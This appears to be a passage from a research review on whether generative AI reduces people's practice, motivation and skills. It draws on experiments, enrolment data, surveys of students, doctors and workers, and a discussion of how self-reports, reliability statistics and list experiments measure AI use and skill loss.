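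### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers, but people chose how to use the chatbot. The 37 who said they hadn't used it scored 12 points higher than the people without access, although both groups had worked alone. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less motivated. All these groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but a test that short could miss such differences.

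Random assignment allows a rough correction for self-selection. If the chatbot made no difference to people who used it for hints or ignored it, those who asked for answers account for the whole 6-point gap between the AI group and the others. They were 61% of the AI group, so they would have lost 6 ÷ 0.61, or about 10 points. Comparing them with people who had no access gives a gap of 12 points, so self-selection would explain only about 2 of those points. The true loss would be larger than 10 points if hints helped people and smaller if hints harmed them.

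People who asked for answers also scored 11 points lower than they had on the initial test, while people without access scored 1 point higher. The drop isn't clear evidence of skill loss, because the final problems were harder: all three initial problems had one step, while two of the three final problems had more. People without access had learned enough from practising alone to keep up with the harder problems, but people who asked for answers had not.

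### Less practice or less patience?

A lack of practice could explain most of these results, even if AI didn't change people's willingness to work. Participants without AI had to attempt 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves and saw the correct solution after each mistake. One of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem, so someone who had worked it out minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. Liu and colleagues say that, at a minimum, AI took the place of practice.

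Adding a third group with neither practice nor AI, the kind of comparison Trattner recommends, could separate the two explanations. If people who had used AI skipped more than this group, a lack of practice could not explain the difference.

The instructions may also have contributed. In the second experiment, the researchers urged the group without AI to take its time and use pen and paper, but told the AI group it could ask for hints, answers or solutions. In the reading experiment, they again urged only the group without AI to take its time. People may have carried these expectations into the final problems, and some in the group without AI would already have had pen and paper ready.

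Losing the chatbot may also have annoyed people. The initial instructions mentioned that it would be unavailable for some problems, but it disappeared without warning. To make the groups more alike, Liu and colleagues gave participants without the chatbot a side panel in the second and third experiments and removed it at the same point. But in the second experiment the panel only repeated three solutions that everyone had already seen, so few people would have missed it. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who get answers in seconds come to expect them, which makes working alone feel slower. If this is true, the effect might fade after a few more problems or build up with daily use, which would have opposite implications for schools.

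Participants received fixed pay ($2.60 to $3.40 for about 15 minutes), so those who rushed earned more per minute. The pay was the same for both groups, so it can't have caused the difference by itself. But participants lost no money by giving up, whereas a pupil who needs fractions for an exam has a reason to continue. Since everyone took the test within minutes of losing the chatbot, the results also don't show whether people would still have been less persistent the next day.

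### Employers' demand for languages

Skipping a fraction problem is very different from deciding not to learn French. If AI lowers the return to a skill, we would expect fewer people to choose to learn it. Languages are a good test of this because machine translation has been improving for years. The earliest sign should be in the job market.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. They found that translator employment was weaker where more people took up Google Translate. In an essay on the research, Frey puts the difference at about 28,000 translator jobs that were never created between 2010 and 2023. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of US translators and interpreters almost stopped growing around 2010 and has fallen more recently.

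Employers in areas with heavy use of Google Translate also advertised fewer jobs that required Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the effect was weaker in IT and engineering. Most people who study a language don't plan to become translators, so a fall in demand for language skills in other jobs would affect many more learners than a fall in demand for translators.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured adoption by local interest in Google Translate. Areas with more interest may differ in other ways, such as immigration or the mix of industries, so the researchers ran further statistical checks, which supported the result for translators. They studied employers' demand rather than students' choices. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, so the results are mainly about older translation software.

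### Language courses before and after ChatGPT

Enrolment in language courses fell for years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the United States, it peaked in 2009. According to Language Magazine, the Modern Language Association's census found 16.6% fewer enrolments in 2021 than in 2016, the largest fall in the census's history. Some of the fall was due to a shrinking student population, which fell by 8% between 2016 and 2020 according to AAC&U, an association of American colleges. Enrolments per student therefore fell by only about 9%. The most recent census, from 2021, predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show any effect of ChatGPT on enrolment.

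Older translation software could have contributed to that fall, but it doesn't explain the differences between languages. Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023) reports that between 2016 and 2021 enrolments fell 34% in German and 27% in Arabic but rose 38% in Korean. Software translates Korean too, so something else must have drawn students to Korean.

Other English-speaking countries had similar problems. In Australia, only 8.6% of final-year school pupils took a language in 2021, a record low according to Worldcrunch. Jack (2024), in *Is AI the final nail in the coffin for modern languages?*, describes how doubts about the value of languages had been growing for years before ChatGPT.

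Enrolment can also fall because universities close courses. By 2021, US colleges had 172 fewer German programmes and 164 fewer French ones, according to Slator's *US Language Course Enrollment Declines*. In the UK, 17 of the universities created since 1992 have dropped their modern language degrees since 2014, leaving only 10 of that group that offer them, according to the Higher Education Policy Institute's *New report shows a catastrophic decline in formal language learning*. Its proposed remedies include recruiting more teachers and keeping a language among the subjects by which England judges its schools, neither of which has much to do with AI. The UK figure is a total since 2014, so it doesn't show whether closures sped up after ChatGPT's release.

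*Language Trends Scotland 2025/26* (Duff, McKelvey and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of the state secondary schools that responded don't run language classes when too few pupils choose them, up from 52% a year earlier. The figure was over 70% in the most deprived areas and 50% in the most affluent.

This rise came after ChatGPT's release, but it is hard to interpret because more than a third of the schools now require at least 10 pupils to run a class. If 11 pupils choose German and two change their minds because of AI, the school cancels the class and enrolment falls by 11, although only two pupils have become less willing to learn. The school could also cancel the class because it has fewer pupils that year or has raised its minimum.

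### More people on Duolingo

The language-learning app Duolingo has kept growing. Duolingo (2025) reported more than 50 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, 36% more than a year earlier. Growth later slowed but sped up again in 2026, to 23% in the second quarter and 29% in the third, as Sanders (2026) reports in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The app had 64.9 million daily users that quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). This growth would be surprising if AI translation had persuaded most people that languages were no longer worth any effort.

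But opening an app takes much less commitment than taking a university course. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* reports that the company attributed its faster second-quarter growth to product improvements, marketing and a one-off campaign to bring back users who had broken their run of daily lessons. These measures can increase daily use without making anyone keener to become fluent. The users also come from all over the world, and many want to learn English for work or migration, so the figures are weak evidence of whether British or American students still want to learn German.

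The fall in language-class enrolment is compatible with the growth in language-app use. Some students may have replaced a class with an app and still be learning, though perhaps less. Others may want only enough of a language for a holiday, much like the office worker who stops at basic Spanish when AI reduces the extra pay for fluency.

### What would show that AI put people off

To show that AI caused people to stop learning languages, researchers would have to compare learners whom translation software affects a lot with learners whom it affects less. The working paper *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* used this approach for translators. Its difference-in-differences analysis found that translators on a large online marketplace got less work after Google switched to much better translation software, based on neural networks, in 2016 and 2017.

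Researchers could do the same with enrolment. American Sign Language would be a useful comparison, much as graph problems were on the mathematics platform ALEKS, because software that translates text can't replace it. If translation software puts students off, enrolments in written languages should move in parallel with those in sign language before each big improvement in the software, then fall relative to them. Sign language did gain students between 2016 and 2021 while most languages lost them, as this explanation predicts. But Korean also gained students, which shows that fashion or culture can easily produce the same pattern.

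Such a study should count how many students apply for a course as well as how many take it, so that a cancelled class doesn't look like a loss of interest. It should also check what students do instead of taking the course, because someone who leaves a French class to practise with a chatbot is still learning French.

The American job adverts could be used for another test. If students are responding to lower returns, enrolment should have fallen most in areas where employers stopped asking for languages, and more among students who wanted a language for work than among those who wanted to talk to their grandparents.

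A randomised trial would provide the most convincing evidence. Before pupils choose their subjects, a group of schools could show a randomly chosen half of the pupils what current translation software can do, including where it fails, then record who signs up for a language and who is still studying it a year later. Most pupils already know about such software, so the researchers would first have to check that the demonstration changed what pupils believed about it. If it did, and both halves signed up and stayed at the same rate, those beliefs would be unlikely to explain falling enrolment.

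## Surveys of attitudes, reliance and perceived loss

Yamamura and Ohtake (2024), in *Views about ChatGPT*, asked adults in Japan whether they still see a need to learn, using an online survey run from 1 to 9 February 2024. Of the 5,133 respondents, 3,433 answered every question the analysis needed. They rated 14 statements about generative AI, three of them about learning, on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for more favourable views.

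| Statement (shortened) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI is good at producing documents, so people don't need to develop writing skills | 2.28 |
| With AI translation, people don't need to learn a foreign language | 2.56 |
| Once AI is as capable as humans, people don't need to learn and improve | 2.19 |

The middle of the scale is 3, so on average people disagreed with all three statements. For most of the statements about learning or about AI taking over human roles, only about 10% chose 4 or 5. The statement on languages had the most support. Its average was 2.56, which suggests that many people were undecided, given how few agreed.

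Men, younger people and ordinary company employees were more likely to agree strongly with all three statements, and teachers were less likely to. Executives and managers agreed more than others about writing and learning in general, but not clearly about languages. Yamamura and Ohtake suggest that this is because managers know how much negotiation depends on good personal communication. Having a university degree made no clear difference.

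People who spent longer on their smartphones were more likely to agree that writing and learning in general are unnecessary, while people who spent longer on computers were less likely to agree. Yamamura and Ohtake infer that phone users see AI as a substitute for learning, and they warn that too much phone use may hamper creativity. The link with phone use is far too weak to support these conclusions. Someone who spent 10% more time than average on a phone was less than 1% more likely to agree strongly that learning is unnecessary. By comparison, someone 10% older than average, or about five years older, was about 14% less likely to agree strongly.

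### What people need and what they plan to do

None of the three statements is about the respondent's own plans. The one on languages ends with "there is no need for humans to learn a foreign language". The office worker who studies Spanish partly for pleasure could agree with that and still continue her course. Someone else could disagree because the country needs interpreters, but not intend to learn a language himself.

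The statements also combine a claim about AI with a conclusion about people. A respondent might reject the statement about writing because she thinks AI writes badly, or because she thinks writing is worth learning however well AI does it. Improvements in AI would change her answer only in the first case. Translation software has improved since February 2024, so the averages may have changed even if people value languages as much as they did then.

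The survey did include a personal version of its questions about documents. On average, people rated letting AI create routine documents at 3.56, but letting it do so "instead of yourself" at 3.35. For documents that need more thought, the averages were almost the same (3.08 and 3.03). Women were about as favourable as men towards AI producing routine documents in general, but less favourable when it would replace their own writing. Answers about people in general can therefore differ from answers about oneself, and we don't know how large the difference would have been for learning.

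### Motivation and the value of a subject

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey in which 915 humanities and social science students judged how AI had affected their own learning.

| Effect of AI on | Better | No real change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency | 96% | 3% | 1% |
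| Motivation for active learning | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Independent thinking | 56% | 18% | 26% |

Five times as many students said they were more motivated as said they were less motivated. Fan and Liu suggest that students can get help from AI without being judged, so exploring a subject on their own is less stressful. They also suggest that students who depend heavily on AI may start to care only about finishing the task.

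Nearly all the students said they learned more efficiently, but about a quarter said their independent thinking had got worse, so at least 22% must have given both answers. These students seem to distinguish how quickly they get through their work from how well they can think without help, much as researchers distinguish assisted performance from skill.

The sample was not typical of Chinese students. About 80% were women, nearly half were studying education, and the researchers recruited some of them because they were easy to reach. The answers also don't show what students were motivated to learn, since someone may study more eagerly with a chatbot and still see less point in learning to write.

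To find out whether AI changes how much pupils value a subject, researchers have to ask about the subject itself. In *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use*, Pan, Glick and Xu (2026) asked pupils in the last two years of public high school in Chihuahua, Mexico, to rate how much they valued maths and writing, and their own ability in each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Pupils gave each rating twice, once for a situation with AI and once for a situation without it. If a pupil gives writing a value of 6 without AI and 4 with it, AI has reduced its value to her by 2 points. Because each pupil is compared with herself, it doesn't matter that some people give high ratings to everything.

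Pan and colleagues do not report that difference. They sorted 6,793 pupils into three groups, putting pupils with similar ratings together, and compared how the groups used AI. In maths, pupils with little confidence and little interest copied answers most often. They averaged 2.69 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always), compared with 2.18 for pupils who were confident and valued the subject. Pupils who valued maths but lacked confidence were more likely than the confident ones to ask for step-by-step guides, which is closer to using AI as a tutor.

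In writing, the pupils with little confidence and little interest used AI the least for most tasks. So low interest in a subject doesn't always go with heavy use of AI, perhaps because pupils who don't care about an essay won't bother to ask for an outline or feedback. The analysis left out pupils who had never used generative AI, so it can't show whether they valued the subjects more.

### Whose skills are people worried about?

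Many surveys ask people whether they fear losing skills, but the answers depend heavily on whose skills the question is about. Goethe University's *Studying in the Age of AI* describes a 2025 survey in which 4,048 people answered questions from the university's writing centre, and 45.5% of them worried about losing their own ability to think critically. Slightly more than half felt that they accomplished less independently when they used AI, but this doesn't imply that they had become less able to work alone.

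The students also said that AI helped them work efficiently, broaden their knowledge and get past difficulties in writing. 78% described writing as an important way to develop ideas and learn, so most had a reason to write even when a chatbot could produce the text for them. According to the university, 72% were tempted to let AI take over whole tasks, especially in reading, despite their reservations.

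Doctors worry much more about AI eroding other people's skills than their own. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Of these, 1,163 answered a question about how much they worried that AI would cause a "loss of skills" in each of three groups. The table shows how many rated their concern 4 or 5 out of 5.

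| Whose skills | Physicians concerned |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Colleagues | 40% |
| The physician's own | 28% |

This pattern could be reasonable, because a trainee who relies on AI may never form a skill that an experienced doctor already has. More early-career physicians (35%) than physicians with over 30 years in practice (21%) were also worried about themselves. But people may also find it easier to imagine a decline in others than in themselves.

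The American Medical Association also reports that 88% of physicians had some concern about skill loss, even if only mild. A headline could therefore accurately give the share of worried doctors as 88% or 28%, depending on whose skills are in question and what level of concern is included.

The same physicians were positive about AI overall. Of them, 76% thought it gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, and 70% expected that handing over some clinical tasks would improve doctors' wellbeing or reduce burnout. This last question didn't cover whether trainees learn from those tasks.

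Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found higher levels of worry, with 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses concerned about deskilling. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 US doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells information and software to health-care organisations. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported these figures as the shares worried about "losing their skills".

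Ipsos asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?" without mentioning the respondent's own skills. It also asked 254 patients, and 68% were concerned. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so they must have been thinking of the people who treat them. Many doctors and nurses were probably thinking of their profession rather than just themselves. The American Medical Association's 28% is a much better estimate of how many doctors fear for their own skills.

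The samples are so small that the gap between the doctors and the nurses could also be due to chance. In the same survey, 61% of each group said generative AI was making it possible to spend more time on patient care.

Teachers, too, often answer questions about other people. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025), a survey of university instructors in the US, includes the statement "I feel that students' own skills degrade when they use GenAI extensively." Instructors may have good grounds for their answers, such as years of marking exams. However, the statement is about extensive use, so an instructor could agree with it and still think that moderate use does no harm.

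### How answers become a score

A single question is easy to understand, but a small change in wording can alter the result, so researchers who study reliance usually combine several questions, called items, into a *scale*. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) gave 60 items to students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State and analysed 118 responses. Students answered each item from 1 to 4, and their score on a scale was the average of their answers to its items.

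Manikonda and colleagues measured two kinds of reliance. *Cognitive reliance* means using AI to recall, organise, combine or evaluate information, or to solve problems. *Early reliance* means going to AI before thinking alone, searching in the usual way or asking an instructor. The distinction is useful because research on retrieval practice suggests that trying to answer first helps people learn. A student who works on a proof for half an hour and then asks AI to check it could score high on cognitive reliance and low on early reliance.

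The early reliance score is the average of four items, so a student who answers 4, 3, 3 and 2 scores 3. The researchers counted "not applicable" as 2.5, the middle of the scale, which can inflate scores for people who hardly use AI. Someone who answers 1, 1, 1 and "not applicable" scores about 1.4, even though her three actual answers were the lowest possible.

The 12 items on academic tasks include "generating practice tests or quizzes" and "completing assignments or significant portions of them". Practice tests are one of the best ways to learn, while having AI complete an assignment is delegation. Both raise the score equally, so two students with the same score could differ in whether they use AI to practice or to do their work for them.

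The scale for negative effects has a similar problem. Its seven items cover harm to critical thinking and a loss of motivation, but also stress, fear of using AI and the feeling that others have an unfair advantage. A student could score fairly high because she worries about her classmates' cheating, even if she has noticed no change in her own thinking.

On average, students rated the items on positive effects at 2.90 out of 4 and those on negative effects at 2.03. The positive items include saving time, getting help when stuck and confidence in one's skills. Students rated their confidence in completing tasks without AI at 3.28 on average, so most did not feel helpless without it.

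### What reliability means

A scale is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually check this with *Cronbach's alpha*, which shows how far people who give high answers to some items also give high answers to the others. Alpha depends on the *correlations* between the items. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if two sets of answers tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and 0 if there is neither tendency.

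If the answers to every item are about equally spread out, the formula is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. Alpha rises with both, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated. The last column of the table gives *r*, calculated from the published alphas using this formula.

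| Scale | Items | Alpha | Average correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Liu, all rating questions | 21 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Manikonda and colleagues, academic tasks | 12 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Manikonda and colleagues, cognitive reliance | 6 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Manikonda and colleagues, negative effects | 7 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Manikonda and colleagues, early reliance | 4 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Fan and Liu treat an alpha above 0.8 as excellent. But their 21 questions cover how students use AI, what it has done for them, what worries them and what they hope for, and there is no reason to expect these to be a single thing. Alpha rises with the number of questions, and with only four questions as loosely related as theirs, it would be 0.66. The scale for early reliance has the lowest alpha in the table, yet its items are more closely related than Fan and Liu's.

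People can be consistently wrong about themselves, so a high alpha does not show that a scale measures what its name suggests. It also does not show whether people would answer the same way a month later, which researchers can check only by asking them again.

Low reliability makes links between scales harder to find, because careless or random answers weaken the observed correlation. To estimate the correlation we would observe, we multiply the true one by the square root of the product of the two alphas. If the true correlation between early reliance and negative effects were 0.40, we would expect these two scales to show only about 0.30 (0.40 × √(0.72 × 0.77)). A weak correlation in a survey may therefore reflect a stronger link that was measured poorly.

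### Reliance goes with both benefits and harms

In Manikonda and colleagues' data, students with higher early reliance on AI reported more harm from it, as the erosion hypothesis predicts. But they also reported more academic benefit, on a scale that includes better grades and retention of course material. Both results are adjusted for the other measures in the survey. Students who asked AI first may have gained in some ways and lost in others, or they may have had more experience of AI to report.

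The link between early reliance and harm was stronger among students who said they checked AI's output carefully. If careful checking protects people, the link should have been weaker. Perhaps students who check more are quicker to notice what they can't do alone.

Students who used several AI tools tended to agree more strongly that AI improved the quality of their academic work than students who used only one, with a correlation of 0.53. This means that if we repeatedly picked one student at random from each group, the one with several tools would give the higher answer 53 percentage points more often than the lower one. The correlation for retaining course material was 0.49, also in favour of students with several tools. Students who used one tool tended to report more confidence in working without AI, with a correlation of 0.25.

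Manikonda and colleagues' measures together accounted for 80% of the differences between students in reported positive effects, but only 30% in reported negative effects. The 80% is probably inflated because the questions overlap. One scale includes brainstorming as a use of AI and another includes generating ideas as a positive effect, so a student who often brainstorms with AI will almost certainly score high on both.

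### Effort and critical thinking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three real examples of that use instead of asking about general habits, and had 936 examples after removing vague and repeated ones. This method has an advantage because people are likely to remember a specific email or report better than their average behaviour over a year.

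The researchers first showed people what might count as critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. People then said whether they had thought critically in each example, and they said yes for 59%. The other 41% isn't evidence of a decline, because the survey had no matching set of tasks done without AI, and some routine tasks need little critical thought anyway.

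People also rated how much effort six mental activities, from recalling facts to judging quality, took with AI compared with doing the task without it. The scale ran from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), and overall people reported less effort. Lee and colleagues measured each activity with one question and analysed it separately, so alpha doesn't apply to these ratings.

The survey measured confidence with questions such as "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?" People were more likely to say they had thought critically if they had more confidence in themselves, and less likely if they had more confidence in the AI. Those who trusted their own skills also tended to report more effort when using AI, especially in judging and applying its answers. The evidence on patent lawyers and the theory of a supervision threshold similarly suggest that people who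 know a job well do more to check the AI's work.

The workers' written answers are more encouraging than the paper's title. Of the 319 workers, 114 described checking information from AI against outside sources, and 125 described checking its output against clear standards, such as whether code ran without errors. Some said they thought critically because they wanted to develop their skills. Others said they didn't because they were short of time or didn't know the subject well enough to improve on the AI's answer.

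Most of this checking is supervision of the AI, though, so we can't tell from the survey whether these workers could still do the tasks well alone.

### Habits of thinking among students

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, tried to measure more lasting habits by surveying 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The questions covered trust in AI, routine use of it, and three habits: reflecting on one's own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

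Their scores are built from subscores. Reflection, for instance, combines a score from three items on why students reflect with another from five items on how they do it. Critical thinking combines openness to other views with scepticism about evidence. Some items are worded in the opposite direction from the rest, and the researchers reverse these before scoring. On a five-point scale, strong agreement with such an item would count as 1 instead of 5. Including these items makes it easier to spot people who agree with every statement.

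Choudhuri and colleagues then fitted a model in which trust leads to routine use, and routine use reduces the three habits. To use invented numbers, if students with 1 SD more trust use AI 0.5 SD more, and students who use it 1 SD more score 0.4 SD lower on reflection, then 1 SD more trust goes with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 SD less reflection through use.

The students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported significantly less of these habits. The pattern was stronger among students who were keen on technology, willing to take risks and confident with computers, and previous experience with AI did not protect them. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens the habits that would limit that reliance.

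The students answered everything in one survey, so the order of events in that cycle is an assumption. Lee and colleagues measured a similar trait, people's general tendency to reflect, but assumed that workers already had it when they came to use AI, not that AI had changed it. Both assumptions are plausible, and students who never liked asking why things work may well be the most likely to give their homework to a chatbot.

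Choudhuri and colleagues also included no outcome in their model for what students gained from AI, such as clearer explanations. They could therefore find that routine users were less engaged, but could not weigh that against any benefit.

### Professional writers who see AI as a rival

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers, who already had skills that could erode. Writers who saw AI more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction. Those who saw it more as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, though writers with a mainly competitive view were less satisfied and under more strain.

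Some writers scored high on both attitudes. They reported high productivity and a lot of skill maintenance, but were less satisfied than writers who saw AI only as a collaborator. If these reports are accurate, people can use AI heavily and still make time to practise, although doing both may make the job less pleasant.

Varanasi and colleagues describe "long-term skill deterioration" as a drawback of collaboration, but they asked writers how much they did to maintain their skills and did not test how well they wrote. They asked about practice because professionals might be unaware of how far their skills had declined.

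## What self-reports can and cannot establish

Many workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues said that they think less hard when they use AI. To conclude from this that AI has reduced their skill, we would have to assume that they described their effort accurately, that less effort means less skill, that AI caused the change, and that they would still be worse at the task without AI. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and researchers have been able to check some of them against chat logs, test scores or timed work.

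### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared what 16 experienced programmers believed about AI with how long their work took (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

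Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so their belief was wrong even at the lower end. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

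The measured times were also self-reports, because the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. They could keep track of the hours they worked but misjudged how long the same work would have taken in the other condition. Most survey questions about the effect of AI ask respondents to make that comparison.

The trial was small and measured speed, not skill. The slowdown it found is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for those 10 and 4% less for the new recruits, although both confidence intervals include no change.

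The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR considers the estimates unreliable for this reason.

A later survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could look at public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. But the survey did not measure anyone's productivity, so it can't show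 how far off the typical answer was.

### Students' guesses about their own learning

Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students to make a similar comparison. After the test in the second week, students guessed how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have got right in the other group. They then made the same guesses about other students.

| | Students without AI | Students with access to AI |
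|---|---|---|
| Guess at their own score | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Gain from AI they expected for themselves | 25.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Gain from AI they expected for others | 14.2 points | 11.2 points |

The measured gain was 3.9 points, but students without AI expected more than six times that. Some of them may have imagined having a chatbot open during the test. Both groups also underestimated their own scores, which averaged 51.2%.

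On average, students with access guessed their own gain to be close to the measured gain, but experience may not have corrected their beliefs. About a third of them had not used the ChatGPT account they were given, so many could reasonably answer zero. Students with access also still expected other students to gain about three times the measured amount. And we can't tell whether individual students guessed well, because nobody can observe how the same student would have done in the other group.

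Students noticed that they had learned something. Among those without AI, self-rated knowledge rose from 1.6 to 4.8 out of 10 during the first session, while test scores rose from 31% to 56%. Both fell over the following week. But the ratings did not reflect the extra learning from AI. Access to AI raised scores on the first test by 7.2 percentage points, which should have raised ratings by about 0.9 if they had followed scores at the same rate as in the group without AI. Instead, students with access rated themselves 0.1 lower than those without, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 lower to 0.3 higher.

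People may therefore notice a large change in their knowledge and miss a smaller one. The study session raised the scores of students without AI by about 1 SD, while the average effect of AI in the 14 pooled trials was 0.19 SD. People would find it hard to notice a gain or loss that small in their own knowledge.

People's errors also vary in direction, so we can't correct survey answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The people who learned to write cover letters with AI didn't notice that they had learned more, while the programmers who learned the Trio library with AI correctly sensed that they had learned less.

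### Uses that people leave out

A week after the first session, the Middlebury students reported using AI less than their chat logs showed, even though a question about past behaviour should be easier to answer than one about what would have happened otherwise. The table gives shares of all students with access.

| What students used AI for | In the logs | In their own reports | Shortfall in the reports |
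|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 18% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 39% |

Some students may have forgotten, or thought that a request for one sentence didn't count as drafting. The AI model the researchers used to classify the logs may also have made mistakes. But forgetting alone would not obviously affect reports of drafting twice as much as reports of explanations. Students may have been less willing to admit to drafting, even though the experiment allowed it, and they would have more reason to hide it in a course that bans AI.

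Survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. *Underreporting of AI use* describes a survey that looked for this bias by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, about 60% said they used AI, but almost 90% said others did. As KQED points out, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating other people's, or both, so the gap doesn't measure how many were lying.

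A *list experiment* can estimate hidden behaviour without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers give half the students a list of harmless statements, such as "I have missed a lecture", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus "I have used AI to cheat". If the average count is 2.10 in the first half and 2.35 in the second, the difference implies that about 25% have used AI to cheat. Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*. Their estimate of AI cheating was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

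Researchers using this method can't identify the students who cheated, so they can't compare those students' test scores with other students' scores.

Hidden use could also explain why large surveys of American high-school students found little or no rise in AI-related cheating compared with the years before ChatGPT, even though the platform data show students rushing through word problems. Rismanchian and colleagues, who point out this discrepancy, suggest that students are embarrassed to report their use, disagree about what counts as misuse, and lack shared terms for the many ways of using AI. The surveys and the platform also measure different things, because a student can save time with AI without thinking of it as cheating.

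### How denial changes a comparison

Hidden use matters when researchers compare the skills of people who say they use AI with those of people who say they don't. Suppose that 29 of every 100 students have AI draft their essays. They average 50 points on a test without AI, and the other 71 average 60, a gap of 10 points. If 12 of the 29 deny it, as the Middlebury figures would suggest, the survey counts them among the students who write for themselves. The average for that group becomes:

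(71 × 60 + 12 × 50) ÷ 83 = 58.6

Suppose 29 students draft with AI but only 17 admit it. If the other 12 are typical of the group, the 17 still average 50, and the gap between them and the students who report not drafting with AI appears to be 8.6 points instead of 10. The survey then underestimates the number of students who draft with AI by 41%, but underestimates the gap by only 14%.

The error can be much larger if the students who deny it aren't typical.

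| Average score of the 12 who deny it | The 17 who admit it | Everyone else | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (typical) | 50.0 | 58.6 | 8.6 |
| 45 (weaker) | 53.5 | 57.8 | 4.3 |
| 55 (stronger) | 46.5 | 59.3 | 12.8 |

If weaker students underreport their reliance on AI because they are more ashamed of it, a survey would miss more than half of the gap in reliance between them and stronger students. If stronger students underreport more because they have more of a reputation to protect, the survey would exaggerate the gap. Researchers can't tell which has happened without usage logs. Even an accurate measure of the gap would not show that relying on AI caused the difference in performance.

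### Effort and confidence as measures of skill

Even accurate reports of effort would be a poor measure of skill. People find a task easier as they get better at it, so less effort can be a sign of learning. Effort can also shift to other tasks. Lee and colleagues found that workers using AI turned to checking its answers and fitting them into their own work. Someone who says a document took less effort to write may be getting less practice at writing and more at editing.

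Asking people how skilled they are doesn't reliably measure their skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that measured people's understanding and use of AI with both self-ratings and a test. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was only 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16. The highest correlation in any of the three studies was 0.21, in a study of 120 people.

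By contrast, two different tests of the same knowledge correlated at 0.58 in one of the studies. Random error can't explain the difference, because that study's main test was fairly reliable (an alpha of 0.83). If the self-ratings were equally reliable, random error would weaken the correlation by only about a sixth. But all three studies came from one research programme and concerned knowledge of AI. People may judge their own writing or arithmetic better, because they have received marks for it for years.

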